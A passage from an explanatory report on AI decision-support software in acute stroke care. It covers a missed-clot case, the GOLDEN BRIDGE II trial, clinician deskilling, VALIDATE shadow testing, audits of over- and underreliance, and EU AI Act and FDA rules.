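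A hypothetical 68-year-old man reaches a local hospital an hour after suddenly losing his speech and the use of his right arm and leg. His eyes are turned to the left and he scores 18 on the NIHSS. His plain CT shows no bleed. Ten minutes after his CT angiogram, the hospital's LVO software, which is cleared for only two arteries, has sent no alert.

The registrar does not let the missing alert delay thrombolysis. The decision to give it depends on the time of onset, the plain CT, the severity of the deficit and any contraindications, none of which the software has assessed.

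Next she considers how likely a blockage is when there is no alert. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients with symptoms like his have a blockage that thrombectomy might treat. In the Houston trial, 29% of thrombectomy patients had clots outside the two arteries, which here would be 174 people. If the software finds none of those and 90% of the other 426, it misses 217 in all. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly gives no alert for 360 of the 400 patients without a blockage. So 217 of the 577 patients with no alert, or more than one in three, have a blockage. Some products find clots outside the arteries they are cleared for, which would lower the figure, but not enough for her to safely stop looking.

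She confirms in the app that the analysis ran, then opens the full angiogram on a diagnostic viewer. The trunk of the left middle cerebral artery is open. One of the branches beyond it seems to stop abruptly, but she isn't sure.

She calls the consultant at the thrombectomy centre, the named contact for disagreements, and asks a colleague to warn the ambulance service that a transfer is likely. She gives the consultant the deficit and the time of onset and asks him to look at the left side. She mentions the software only after he has given his own reading, so that it can't influence him. He sees a clot in the M2 segment. Whether to remove a clot there is a matter of judgement, but the consultant making that decision has now seen the artery and knows how ill the patient is.

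If the consultant had found every artery open, the software would have been right and the check would have taken a few minutes. The team would still have had to find the cause of the man's symptoms, which might have been a seizure, low blood sugar or a clot that had already broken up.

### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

The strongest evidence that AI support can improve outcomes after stroke comes from a later stage of care. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports the results of GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which enrolled 21,603 people at 77 Chinese hospitals between January 2021 and June 2023. All had an ischaemic stroke and entered hospital within seven days of first symptoms, so many would have arrived too late for thrombolysis or thrombectomy.

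The software found and described strokes on MRI scans, classified their likely cause, and recommended guideline-based treatment to prevent another stroke. The cause matters because a clot that formed in the heart calls for different preventive drugs from one that formed in a narrowed neck artery.

It was a cluster trial, in which the researchers randomised whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Otherwise, a doctor who used the software for one patient might have applied what she learned to the next, who was supposed to receive usual care. According to *GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, the registration summary from the lead hospital, Beijing Tiantan Hospital, the researchers took account of each hospital's grade and region when they assigned the groups. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 80 randomised hospitals, three more than appear in the results.

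| | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 38 | 39 |
| Patients | 11,054 | 10,549 |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |

A new vascular event meant another stroke, a heart attack or death from a vascular cause. At three months, the difference was about one fewer event for every 95 patients. After adjustment, the rate was 26% lower with the software (confidence interval 7% to 42%). Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly.

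Vascular events fell but disability did not. These results are compatible, although an emergency physician who rated the paper for JournalWise, a service of the American College of Physicians, found the combination slightly anomalous. Even if every prevented event would have disabled the patient, disability would have fallen by only about one percentage point, and the first stroke had already determined how disabled most patients were.

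When the team presented the trial at a 2025 conference, NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported significantly fewer deaths at six and 12 months. The published paper finds no significant difference in deaths. The estimated effect on vascular events barely changed, but the evidence for it weakened, with the p-value rising from below 0.001 to 0.01. This would fit a stricter adjustment for patients in the same hospital tending to have similar results.

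The trial tested the software together with other measures, and Li and colleagues call the intervention "multifaceted". According to the registration summary, it was to include support for neurologists in using the system, and BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports that physicians received training. Doctors also knew which group their hospital was in, which may have made those with the software more attentive to guidelines.

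Training and support can improve stroke care without AI. *Process Evaluation of an Effective Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* describes STELAR, an Australian programme that a randomised trial had tested by 2018. Hospital staff attended two workshops, chose two or three aspects of care to improve, appointed local "change champions" and received two months of remote support. So some of the benefit in China could have come from the training and attention that accompanied the software.

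The improvement in quality scores may not fully explain the recorded benefit. The trial counted between seven and eight recommended items of care per patient, so a difference of 1.6 percentage points means about 12 more items delivered for every 100 patients. Even if each extra item went to a different patient with the average 3.9% risk and removed that risk completely, this would prevent about half an event per 100 patients, while the trial recorded a difference of about one. The extra care may have gone to patients at higher risk, or the software may have improved aspects of care the score does not capture, such as the choice of drug. The true benefit may also be smaller than 26%, since the confidence interval includes lower values.

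A trial with a third group of hospitals, given the training but not the software, could separate the effect of the training from that of the software. Records of how doctors responded to the recommendations would also help. If doctors rarely opened the recommendations, the software can hardly explain the benefit. The original trial's abstract gives no acceptance or override rates, but such data can be collected. Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, logged how Dutch general practitioners used a system for patients with atrial fibrillation and how they responded to its advice.

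Measuring overreliance requires judging which recommendations were wrong and counting how many of those doctors followed. An acceptance rate alone is not enough, because doctors who accept 95% of recommendations may be making good use of sound advice or accepting bad advice without question. GOLDEN BRIDGE II supports giving hospitals AI decision-support software together with training, but it provides no evidence that the training taught doctors to spot the software's mistakes.

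The benefit may also be smaller elsewhere. A neurologist who rated the paper for JournalWise expected such systems to help most where hospitals follow guidelines poorly or care varies widely. The funders included several public bodies and a technology company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology.

### Loss of skill

Even good software could make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025.

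One study examined colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. If the AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a spot and searched less carefully when it was off. Practice without the software would help with lost skill, while a reminder that it is off might be enough to correct less careful searching.

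Training with AI may improve beginners' skills rather than weaken them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since examined both learning and deskilling in a prospective Norwegian trial of doctors with different levels of experience.

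Colonoscopy is only a rough guide to stroke care, because an endoscopist searches a moving picture in real time, while a stroke doctor can scroll back through an angiogram as often as she needs to. But stroke doctors also need to be able to work unaided, because the software sometimes gives no valid output. Patient movement often makes perfusion software fail, and it also makes images harder for people to read. A registrar who has always taken the ASPECTS from the software would then have to score a difficult scan with little practice.

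Regularly reading scans without the software is a precaution that takes little effort. Trainees could score a few scans each week before looking at the software's result, then compare their answers with a senior colleague's as well as the software's, because comparing with the software alone would teach them to repeat its mistakes. If the department keeps the scores, it can also see whether its doctors' unaided accuracy is falling.

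## How can a hospital detect misuse before and after a tool goes live?

Before launch, a hospital can run a tool on its own patients with the output hidden from doctors. This shows how accurate the tool is at that hospital, but not how doctors will use it. After launch, the hospital can measure overreliance and underreliance only if it records what doctors thought before seeing the output and what they decided afterwards. VALIDATE, a European research tool that predicts recovery from stroke, is a good example because its developers have published their early worries about misuse and their plan for testing it.

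### What VALIDATE shows a doctor

*Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues, 2026) describes VALIDATE, a mobile app linked to a computer inside the hospital. The app predicts the probability of each mRS score from 0 to 6 at three months if the patient receives thrombolysis, thrombectomy, both, or neither. Users can also choose a cut-off to group the scores into favourable and unfavourable outcomes. With its predictions, the app shows the model's confidence and a picture of how much each piece of clinical information contributed.

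The app makes up to three predictions for each patient: one from the clinical data, one after the plain CT and one after the CT angiogram. It can make a prediction even when some of the information is missing. This is convenient in an emergency, but the prediction may be less accurate, so a hospital also has to check how complete the data were. The computer saves every prediction with its inputs, confidence and time, so an auditor can later see which data the model used.

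IBM iX, which works on the software, says the tool is meant to help doctors choose the treatment that offers the best possible recovery. That goal is more ambitious than predicting recovery, because four predictions that each look accurate can still misstate the treatment effect when compared.

### What the project's own staff worried about

*Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* (Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops about the app's ethics, held in January and February 2023 while the team was still deciding what the app should do. The 20 participants were project staff from eight institutions, including neurologists, a radiologist, software developers and patient representatives. They worked in five small groups, each meeting online for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they told stories about real or imagined ethical problems. In the second, they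 ranked the problems and tried to turn the most important one into a measurable requirement.

Deference to the tool and the need for explanations each came up 16 times, more often than anything else. In one story, a clinician rejected a recommendation because it went against their feeling about the patient. Participants also worried about who would be liable if a doctor overrode the tool and the patient did badly. Some thought the tool could reduce errors by inexperienced doctors, but one participant said they would rather wake a senior colleague.

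Participants also worried that doctors would lose skills, or never gain them. One imagined a doctor with no experience of stroke who feeds all the data into the AI: "I never try to learn myself". Others wanted to know which cases the tool could be used for, how uncertain its predictions were and what data it was trained on.

The requirements from the workshops included a defined intended purpose and a rule that doctors must be able to see the tool's limitations in the app during an emergency. One group wanted error rates to be similar for minority groups and the majority. Another wanted a randomised trial to show that inexperienced doctors using the tool get results at least as good as those of stroke specialists. A hospital can test requirements like these, for example by giving a registrar the app in a simulated emergency and timing how long she takes to find which patients it does not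 cover.

However, each group drafted requirements only for the problem it had ranked first: privacy, explanations, transparency or, for two groups, validity. No group ranked deference first, and none of the requirements that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues list sets a limit on how often doctors may follow a wrong prediction.

The workshops were also small, and everyone in them worked on the project. No stroke patients took part, one group had no clinician, and in another the junior members spoke less than their boss. The workshops are useful for finding concerns to investigate, but they cannot show how common the problems would be.

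### Testing the model with its predictions hidden

In shadow mode, a tool runs on real patients, but the treating team cannot see its output. The VALIDATE protocol, published in October 2026, describes a shadow-mode study of 200 patients at stroke centres in Barcelona, Heidelberg and Jerusalem. A researcher follows the stroke team, enters each patient's details into the app and runs the predictions. Three months later, staff who have not seen the predictions assess how disabled the patient is.

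The model is locked, meaning nobody retrains or adjusts it during the study. If the developers improved it halfway through, the results would come from two versions, and hospitals couldn't be sure which one they were getting.

Rubiera and colleagues will go on to a trial in which doctors can see the predictions only if the tool meets four thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Score on a standard usability questionnaire (maximum 100) | At least 68 |
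| Technical failures | At most 10% |
| Median time from arrival to prediction | At most 25 minutes |
| AUROC | At least 0.75 |

The time limit is long. Rubiera and colleagues put the time from arrival to treatment at about 30 minutes, so a prediction that takes 25 minutes may appear after the doctor has decided.

The accuracy threshold applies only to how well the model ranks patients. The researchers also plan to measure calibration and compare it between groups such as men and women, but a poor result alone would not stop the trial. The AUROC estimate will also be imprecise. If half of the 200 patients become independent, a measured AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.07 in each direction, so the true value could be well below the threshold.

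The model's developers adapted it using older records from the same three hospitals, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an EU summary of the project. The patients in the shadow study are new, but the model has already learned from these hospitals' patients and routines, so a hospital elsewhere would need its own test.

In an abstract, Rubiera reports that the study enrolled 290 patients over 17 months. The usability score was 82.1, well above the threshold. The accuracy analysis is still under way. All the patients had at least one prediction, but only 62% had all three. The study included 38% of the eligible patients who arrived during office hours, while the protocol's target was to use the tool in at least 70%. This shortfall doesn't block the trial, because enrollment depended on when a researcher was free to follow the team.

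Neurologists agreed with the predictions in 28% of cases and would have changed the treatment in 9%, or about 26 patients. Nobody can tell whether the low agreement reflects underreliance until the accuracy results are in. If most of the predictions they disagreed with turn out to be wrong, the neurologists were right to be sceptical. Rubiera also reports that users had difficulty understanding the app's charts but still gave it an excellent usability score. A hospital should therefore test whether doctors can correctly explain what a prediction means, as well as asking whether they find the app easy to use.

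### Trying out a cleared product on local patients

A hospital can use shadow mode to test a product that regulators have already cleared. Northwell Health, an American hospital group, did this with Aidoc's software for finding brain aneurysms. Finding aneurysms is a different task from finding blocked arteries in acute stroke, but both use the same kind of CT angiogram. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the software ran on 3,856 scans while radiologists read them as usual without seeing its results. The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%. When the software marked an aneurysm, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the radiologists.

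*AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) reports that AI software marked 101 possible aneurysms that were not in the radiologists' reports. Specialist neuroradiologists confirmed 55 and rejected 46. The radiologists had found 30 aneurysms that the software missed.

The benefit differed between inpatients and outpatients. Among inpatients, the software found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more false alarms than that. A hospital group with similar results could turn the alerts on for its wards and leave them off in its outpatient clinics, an option it would have missed by looking only at the overall figures.

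Both sensitivities are probably too high. The specialists reviewed the scans on which the software and the radiologists disagreed, and the published percentages fit a total of 195 aneurysms, the number found by the software, the radiologists or both. That total would leave out any aneurysm that both missed. To find those, a hospital has to re-read at least a random sample of the scans on which neither found an aneurysm.

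A product can perform far worse at a particular hospital than its reputation suggests. In *Worthwhile or Not*, a university hospital tested aneurysm software on 854 routine brain MRI scans. The software flagged 26.5% of them, although at most 7.7% of the patients seemed to have an aneurysm. Between 79% and 95% of its findings were false, depending on how the hospital counted doubtful cases, and 111 of the 314 findings were not on an artery. The hospital discovered these errors, which would likely lead doctors to rely on the software too little, before doctors started using it.

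If the hidden output in a shadow test shows a blocked artery that the doctors have missed, the patient may still be treatable. Before the test starts, the hospital should decide whether someone outside the treating team will watch the results as they arrive and, if so, when that person must alert the treating doctors.

### Which studies show how doctors respond to a wrong prediction

A shadow-mode study cannot show how doctors would respond to a wrong output, because the outputs are hidden from them. VALIDATE could pass all four thresholds and still lead doctors to withhold thrombectomy from patients who would have benefited.

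It is also hard to tell when an outcome prediction is wrong. If the tool gives a patient a 30% chance of independence and she dies, the prediction may still have been sound, because a 30% chance means that about seven in ten such patients won't become independent. Researchers can show that predictions are wrong by comparing them with outcomes across many patients, or they can deliberately make some predictions wrong.

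A simulation does the latter without putting anyone at risk. Doctors would read the records of past patients, write down a treatment decision, see the tool's predictions and decide again. The researchers would alter the predictions in some cases, for instance by lowering a patient's chance of independence with thrombectomy from 40% to 15%. The share of doctors who then withdrew their offer of thrombectomy would measure overreliance. The unaltered cases would show how often doctors ignored good predictions.

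*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* is the protocol for IDEAL, a trial with real patients that uses a working model and a sham one. The sham serves as a placebo, giving radiologists the experience of using the software without its help. In an earlier test on 1,810 cases, the working model recognised 93% of patients with an aneurysm and the sham recognised 2%. Both raised false alarms in about a fifth of patients without one. Because the sham leaves almost every real aneurysm unmarked, it could also show whether radiologists search less carefully when the software finds nothing. For that, the researchers would need to know how many aneurysms the same radiologists find without software.

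If VALIDATE meets its thresholds, Rubiera and colleagues plan a randomised trial comparing treatment decisions with and without the tool. Such a trial can show whether the tool does more good than harm overall. Zhang and colleagues tested other software this way by randomising 77 Chinese hospitals. To measure how wrong predictions affect doctors' decisions, the trial would also have to record each doctor's decision before and after they see the prediction.

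### An audit of 100 cases

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can measure reliance with an audit. Suppose a stroke department reviews 100 CT angiograms. For each scan, a doctor records whether a large artery is blocked, sees the software's answer, and then gives her final answer. Later, a panel that hasn't seen the doctor's or the software's answers decides what the scan shows.

| | Doctor right at first | Doctor wrong at first |
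|---|---|---|
| Software right (80 cases) | 60, who all kept their answer | 20, of whom 12 switched to the right answer |
| Software wrong (20 cases) | 15, of whom 6 switched to the wrong answer | 5, who all kept their answer |

Overreliance can be seen only where the software was wrong and the doctor had been right, because only there did she have a correct answer to lose:

overreliance = right answers given up / right answers contradicted by the software = 6/15 = 40%

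Underreliance can be seen only where the software was right and the doctor had been wrong:

underreliance = wrong answers kept / wrong answers contradicted by the software = 8/20 = 40%

The doctors were right in 75 of 100 cases at first and in 81 at the end. They corrected 12 mistakes but also changed six right answers to wrong ones. The improvement is real, but a manager who saw only the rise from 75% to 81% would miss the six new mistakes. Without them, the doctors would have reached 87%.

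The rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator, so a report should state which one it uses. The strict measure of automation bias described earlier, which Rosbach and colleagues used in pathology, divides the six harmful switches by all 100 cases and gives 6%. That figure measures how often the problem occurs in the department's work. The 40% is how often doctors who had the right answer gave it up when the software was wrong.

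### Why an override rate is not enough

Many software systems can count how often users reject their advice. In the audit, the doctors overrode the software 17 times, nine rightly and eight wrongly. Two other departments with the same software and the same first answers could have the same override rate.

| Department | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
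|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the audit above) | 9 of 15 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 81% |
| B | 15 of 15 | 2 of 20 | 0% | 10% | 93% |
| C | 0 of 15 | 17 of 20 | 100% | 85% | 63% |

All three departments have an override rate of 17%, but Department B uses the software very well. Department C would do much better without it, since its doctors were right in 75% of cases on their own. A target override rate would therefore be useless, and it might push doctors to agree or disagree with the software just to meet it.

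To calculate the two rates, a hospital has to record five things for each case:

- the doctor's own answer, with the time, before she sees the output
- the output exactly as she saw it, including any warning and the software version
- her final decision
- the right answer, from people who do not know what she or the software said
- whether the case was inside the software's validated scope

The doctor's own answer is usually not recorded, because most software shows its result straight away and nobody writes down what the doctor thought before seeing it. The app could ask for this answer with a single tap. In an emergency this must not hold up an alert, so the hospital could collect answers only from doctors who open the scan before the software has finished, or from a second doctor who reads the scan later without knowing the software's result. The second doctor's answer would be a rough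 substitute for what the treating doctor thought.

Asking for a first answer may also reduce the overreliance the hospital is trying to measure. In the experiment with lay volunteers described earlier, designs that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance. A department that asks for first answers only during its audit may therefore find less overreliance than it normally has.

The panel should also review cases where the doctor and the software agree. In the audit, the doctor's first answer matched the software's in 65 cases, and both were wrong in five of them. If the panel had reviewed only the other 35 cases, the department would have put its final accuracy at 86% instead of 81%.

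Small audits give very rough estimates. With six switches in 15 cases, the true rate of overreliance could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. To narrow the margin of error to ten percentage points either way, the department would need about 90 cases in which the software contradicted a right answer, which would take about 600 scans. If the software were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 20%, the department would need about 2,500 scans. Few stroke units could collect that many alone, so hospitals with the same product would have to pool their figures, or a department could get a quicker estimate from a drill with deliberate errors.

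For an outcome-prediction tool such as VALIDATE, the panel could judge whether each treatment decision was reasonable given what the team knew at the time, since the scan doesn't show a right answer to check against. Rubiera and colleagues also plan to compare the tool's preferred treatment with the one the patient received. This is easier but less informative, because the doctors and the tool may agree on the wrong treatment.

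### What to watch after launch

A tool that did well in its shadow test may do worse a year later. One participant in the VALIDATE workshops pointed out that a hospital's patients change over time, and wanted a system that signals when a model needs retraining. Simple counts can serve this purpose, but they may take months to show a decline. At a hospital with 200 large vessel occlusions a year, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise missed blockages from fewer than two a month to just over three. That change would be hard to notice in one month's figures, but over a year it would mean 40 missed blockages instead of 20.

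The hospital should break the counts down by artery, scanner and type of patient, and also count the scans for which the software gave no valid result. Self-fulfilling predictions make an outcome-prediction tool's later accuracy harder to interpret.

Use outside a tool's scope often leaves traces in records that hospitals already keep. If the log shows that a team stood down at 02:10 and no doctor opened the angiogram until 02:40, the team probably took the missing alert to mean that there was no blockage. A search for patients whose M2 blockage was found only in the radiologist's report would show whether doctors are relying on software that doesn't cover that branch. These checks need no extra work from the doctors on duty, but someone has to read the notes before drawing conclusions, because a colleague may have looked at the scan on another screen.

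An audit of disagreements can show which patients' scans the software tends to misread. In *Rogue AI*, four radiologists compared their readings of 140 CT angiograms with the software's analysis over three months. They disagreed with it on 39 (28%), including 14 disagreements about large vessel occlusion and 12 about bleeding. The five examples they describe include a brain deprived of oxygen, a colloid cyst and an artery that surgeons had rerouted. A department could list these examples on the card it gives to new users. The audit did not measure how often the software's mistakes changed a diagnosis.

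A shadow test covers only the version the hospital tested, so each update needs its own check. Before switching, the hospital could run a few hundred old scans through both versions and have a radiologist review every scan on which the results differ. This would help show whether the new version reads one artery better but another worse. Staff also need to know about the change, because a doctor who has learned that the software often misreads calcified arteries may keep dismissing those alerts after an update has fixed the problem.

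Incident reports can reveal problems that the counts miss, such as a phone that did not ring or a screen that two doctors read differently. They can't show how often these problems occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported. They are most useful if the hospital's ordinary reporting form asks whether an AI output was available, what it was, and whether an expected alert failed to arrive. Near misses are worth reporting too, because when a registrar catches a wrong output in time, the report can warn colleagues about that kind of mistake before it harms a patient.

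A hospital also needs data from before a tool's launch to judge any change afterwards. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Support Software for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025) describes a rural American network of 17 sites that treats stroke patients by video link. The network collected data on every patient it assessed in the three months before it installed imaging software and in the three months after. This kind of comparison can show that doctors have begun to treat or transfer different patients, although other changes in the same months may be responsible.

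Some evaluations measure how much clinicians use a tool. Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley's *Final evaluation report of e-Stroke* found that the software processed over 97% of scans, in four minutes on average, and that clinicians used it more over time, according to a summary from the software's manufacturer. The processing figures help spot technical failures. Growing use is harder to interpret, because it could mean that doctors had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking it.

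## What do regulators require, and who is responsible for misuse?

Regulators in Europe and the United States make manufacturers state what a stroke tool is for, but so far they require little of the hospitals that use it. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias and sets duties for hospitals, but for AI in medical devices those duties don't start until 2 August 2028. Until then, if misuse harms a patient, courts will mostly apply ordinary negligence and product liability law. Many clinicians expect to be blamed, even for errors they could not realistically have noticed.

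### What the European Union requires of manufacturers

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose through its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, and may not promote the device for anything else. A company would break this rule if it certified its software for triage and then advertised it as a way to rule out blocked arteries, but a doctor who uses it that way on her own initiative would not.

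The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is required for most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. LVO, perfusion and treatment-recommendation products would therefore normally count as high-risk.

Manufacturers of these systems must plan for misuse. The current text of the AI Act, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which such misuse could endanger health. The FDA's 2022 letter on LVO software makes it hard for a manufacturer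 to argue that doctors treating an alert as a diagnosis is unforeseeable. The instructions must also give the system's tested accuracy, anything known to affect it and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups of patients.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do the things in the left-hand column below. The examples on the right do not come from the Act.

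| What overseers must be able to do | Possible example in LVO software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | The app lists the arteries it covers and reports failed analyses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the software sent no alert for a real blockage |
| Interpret the output correctly | "Nothing found" looks different from "not analysed" |
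| Disregard or override the output | A doctor can call the thrombectomy team without an alert |
| Stop the system | The hospital can switch off alerts after a faulty update |

The wording on automation bias is weak because it requires only that people can stay aware of the tendency. In the experiments described earlier, brief written warnings changed few clinicians' decisions, so a manufacturer could add a warning banner without much reducing overreliance. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risk, including under foreseeable misuse. An assessor could therefore ask how often doctors accepted wrong outputs in testing, although the Act sets no acceptable rate.

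For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, the Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. It has no such rule for medical devices, so manufacturers and hospitals have to work out their own checks. There is a good reason for the difference, since a compulsory second reader could delay a stroke patient's treatment.

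### What it requires of hospitals

Hospitals are "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Article 26 requires them to take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would have trouble showing that its oversight met this standard if the only overseer at night were a new registrar who had nobody to call and no power to summon the thrombectomy team when they disagreed with the software's result.

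Hospitals must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must immediately report any serious incident, defined to include an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health. An overlooked blockage could qualify because the software's failure to alert staff contributed to the harm. It is less clear whether a miss counts as a malfunction when the manufacturer has disclosed that the software finds only 87% of blockages.

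The Act requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the hospital controls them and no other law sets a different period. Six months is long enough to compare a prediction with the patient's mRS at three months, but a family may not make a claim until much later. To measure overreliance, a hospital also needs a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the output, but the Act doesn't require the log to include this.

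Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who use AI. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, requires them only to take measures that support its development, and states that they need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the burden on organisations, particularly small ones, as the reason for the change.

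A large hospital can carry that burden more easily than a small company. Organisations must still take account of the setting in which staff use the AI, so a general online course would be a poor way to comply. A registrar who doesn't know which arteries the software covers can miss a treatable stroke. But a hospital that offered sensible training would probably meet the duty even if some doctors learned little from it.

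The literacy duty also covers chatbots if staff use them on the hospital's behalf. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of an existing AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to recommend thrombolysis might therefore take on the manufacturer's duties as well. These rules apply less clearly to a doctor who types one case into a chatbot on her own phone.

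### Which date applies to stroke tools

Under the Omnibus, Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply to high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because the Act lists their use in Annex III.

The word "triage" could cause confusion, because Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. Osborne Clarke notes that a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes draft guidelines in which the European Commission accepts that some of these systems may also be medical devices. LVO software analyses scans and needs certification as a device, so the 2028 date probably applies. A hospital that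 buys a program to rank all patients arriving in its emergency department should ask the supplier which date applies.

The rules cover a system already on the market before the date they take effect for it only if its design later changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for use by public authorities, its manufacturer and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An unchanged LVO product in a private hospital could therefore remain exempt indefinitely, while the same product in a public hospital might not, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

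Manufacturers' duties may also shrink. Device companies wanted to follow device law alone, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz reports that the EU's member states and Parliament did not adopt that proposal in the Omnibus. Instead, the Commission can limit specific duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce the manufacturer's oversight duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

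The separate reform of device law could still change this. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, but its position is not law.

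### How the FDA decides what counts as a device

In the United States, some decision-support software does not need FDA clearance. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), Congress excluded certain software from the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To be excluded, software for health professionals must meet all four of the following criteria.

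| Criterion | How stroke tools compare |
|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images or signals | LVO, ASPECTS and perfusion software all fail |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines | A program that uses the NIHSS score and time of onset could pass |
| 3. It supports a professional's decision or gives her recommendations | A list of suitable treatments could pass |
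| 4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so she need not rely mainly on the software | A program that shows the rule and the patient facts it used has a better chance than one that shows only an answer |

Most current stroke products fail the first criterion because they read scans, so they remain devices. The DocNotes blog *clinical decision support* (2026) likewise interprets the latest FDA guidance to mean that software that detects stroke from real-time data is still regulated, while guideline matching and calculators of long-term risk can be exempt. It is harder to classify programs that use no images, such as one that applies the thrombolysis guideline to facts a doctor enters.

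The FDA's 2022 guidance would have treated that program as a device because the decision is urgent. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency's third criterion took into account both how automated the software was, since automation can lead to automation bias, and whether the decision was time-critical. The FDA was concerned that people are more prone to automation bias when they have too little time to consider other information. That concern fits stroke decisions well, although the pathology experiment with an on-screen countdown found only mixed support for the idea that time pressure increases automation bias.

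In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance, and lawyers disagree about what happened to the rule on urgent decisions. JD Supra reports that the agency removed both factors. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* and the National Law Review report that it moved them to the fourth criterion, where urgency now counts against an exemption without automatically ruling it out. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* concludes that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. One explanation for the conflict, from the National Law Review, is that the document still contains at least one passage with the old rule, possibly by oversight.

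The move to the fourth criterion makes sense for stroke, because a doctor with only two minutes may be unable to check a program's advice even if the program shows every rule behind it. Until the FDA clarifies the leftover passage, a developer of thrombolysis software would be unwise to assume that the software is exempt.

Under the revision, the FDA also plans not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will judge when only one option is appropriate. This can be disputed in stroke care, as when the specialist and the hospital disagreed in the GPT-4 study described earlier.

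Commentators also disagree about how much the revision matters overall. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. DocNotes thinks it meaningfully expands what software can do without FDA oversight. According to the National Law Review, the FDA rejected a petition against its 2022 positions as recently as January 2025. It then made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

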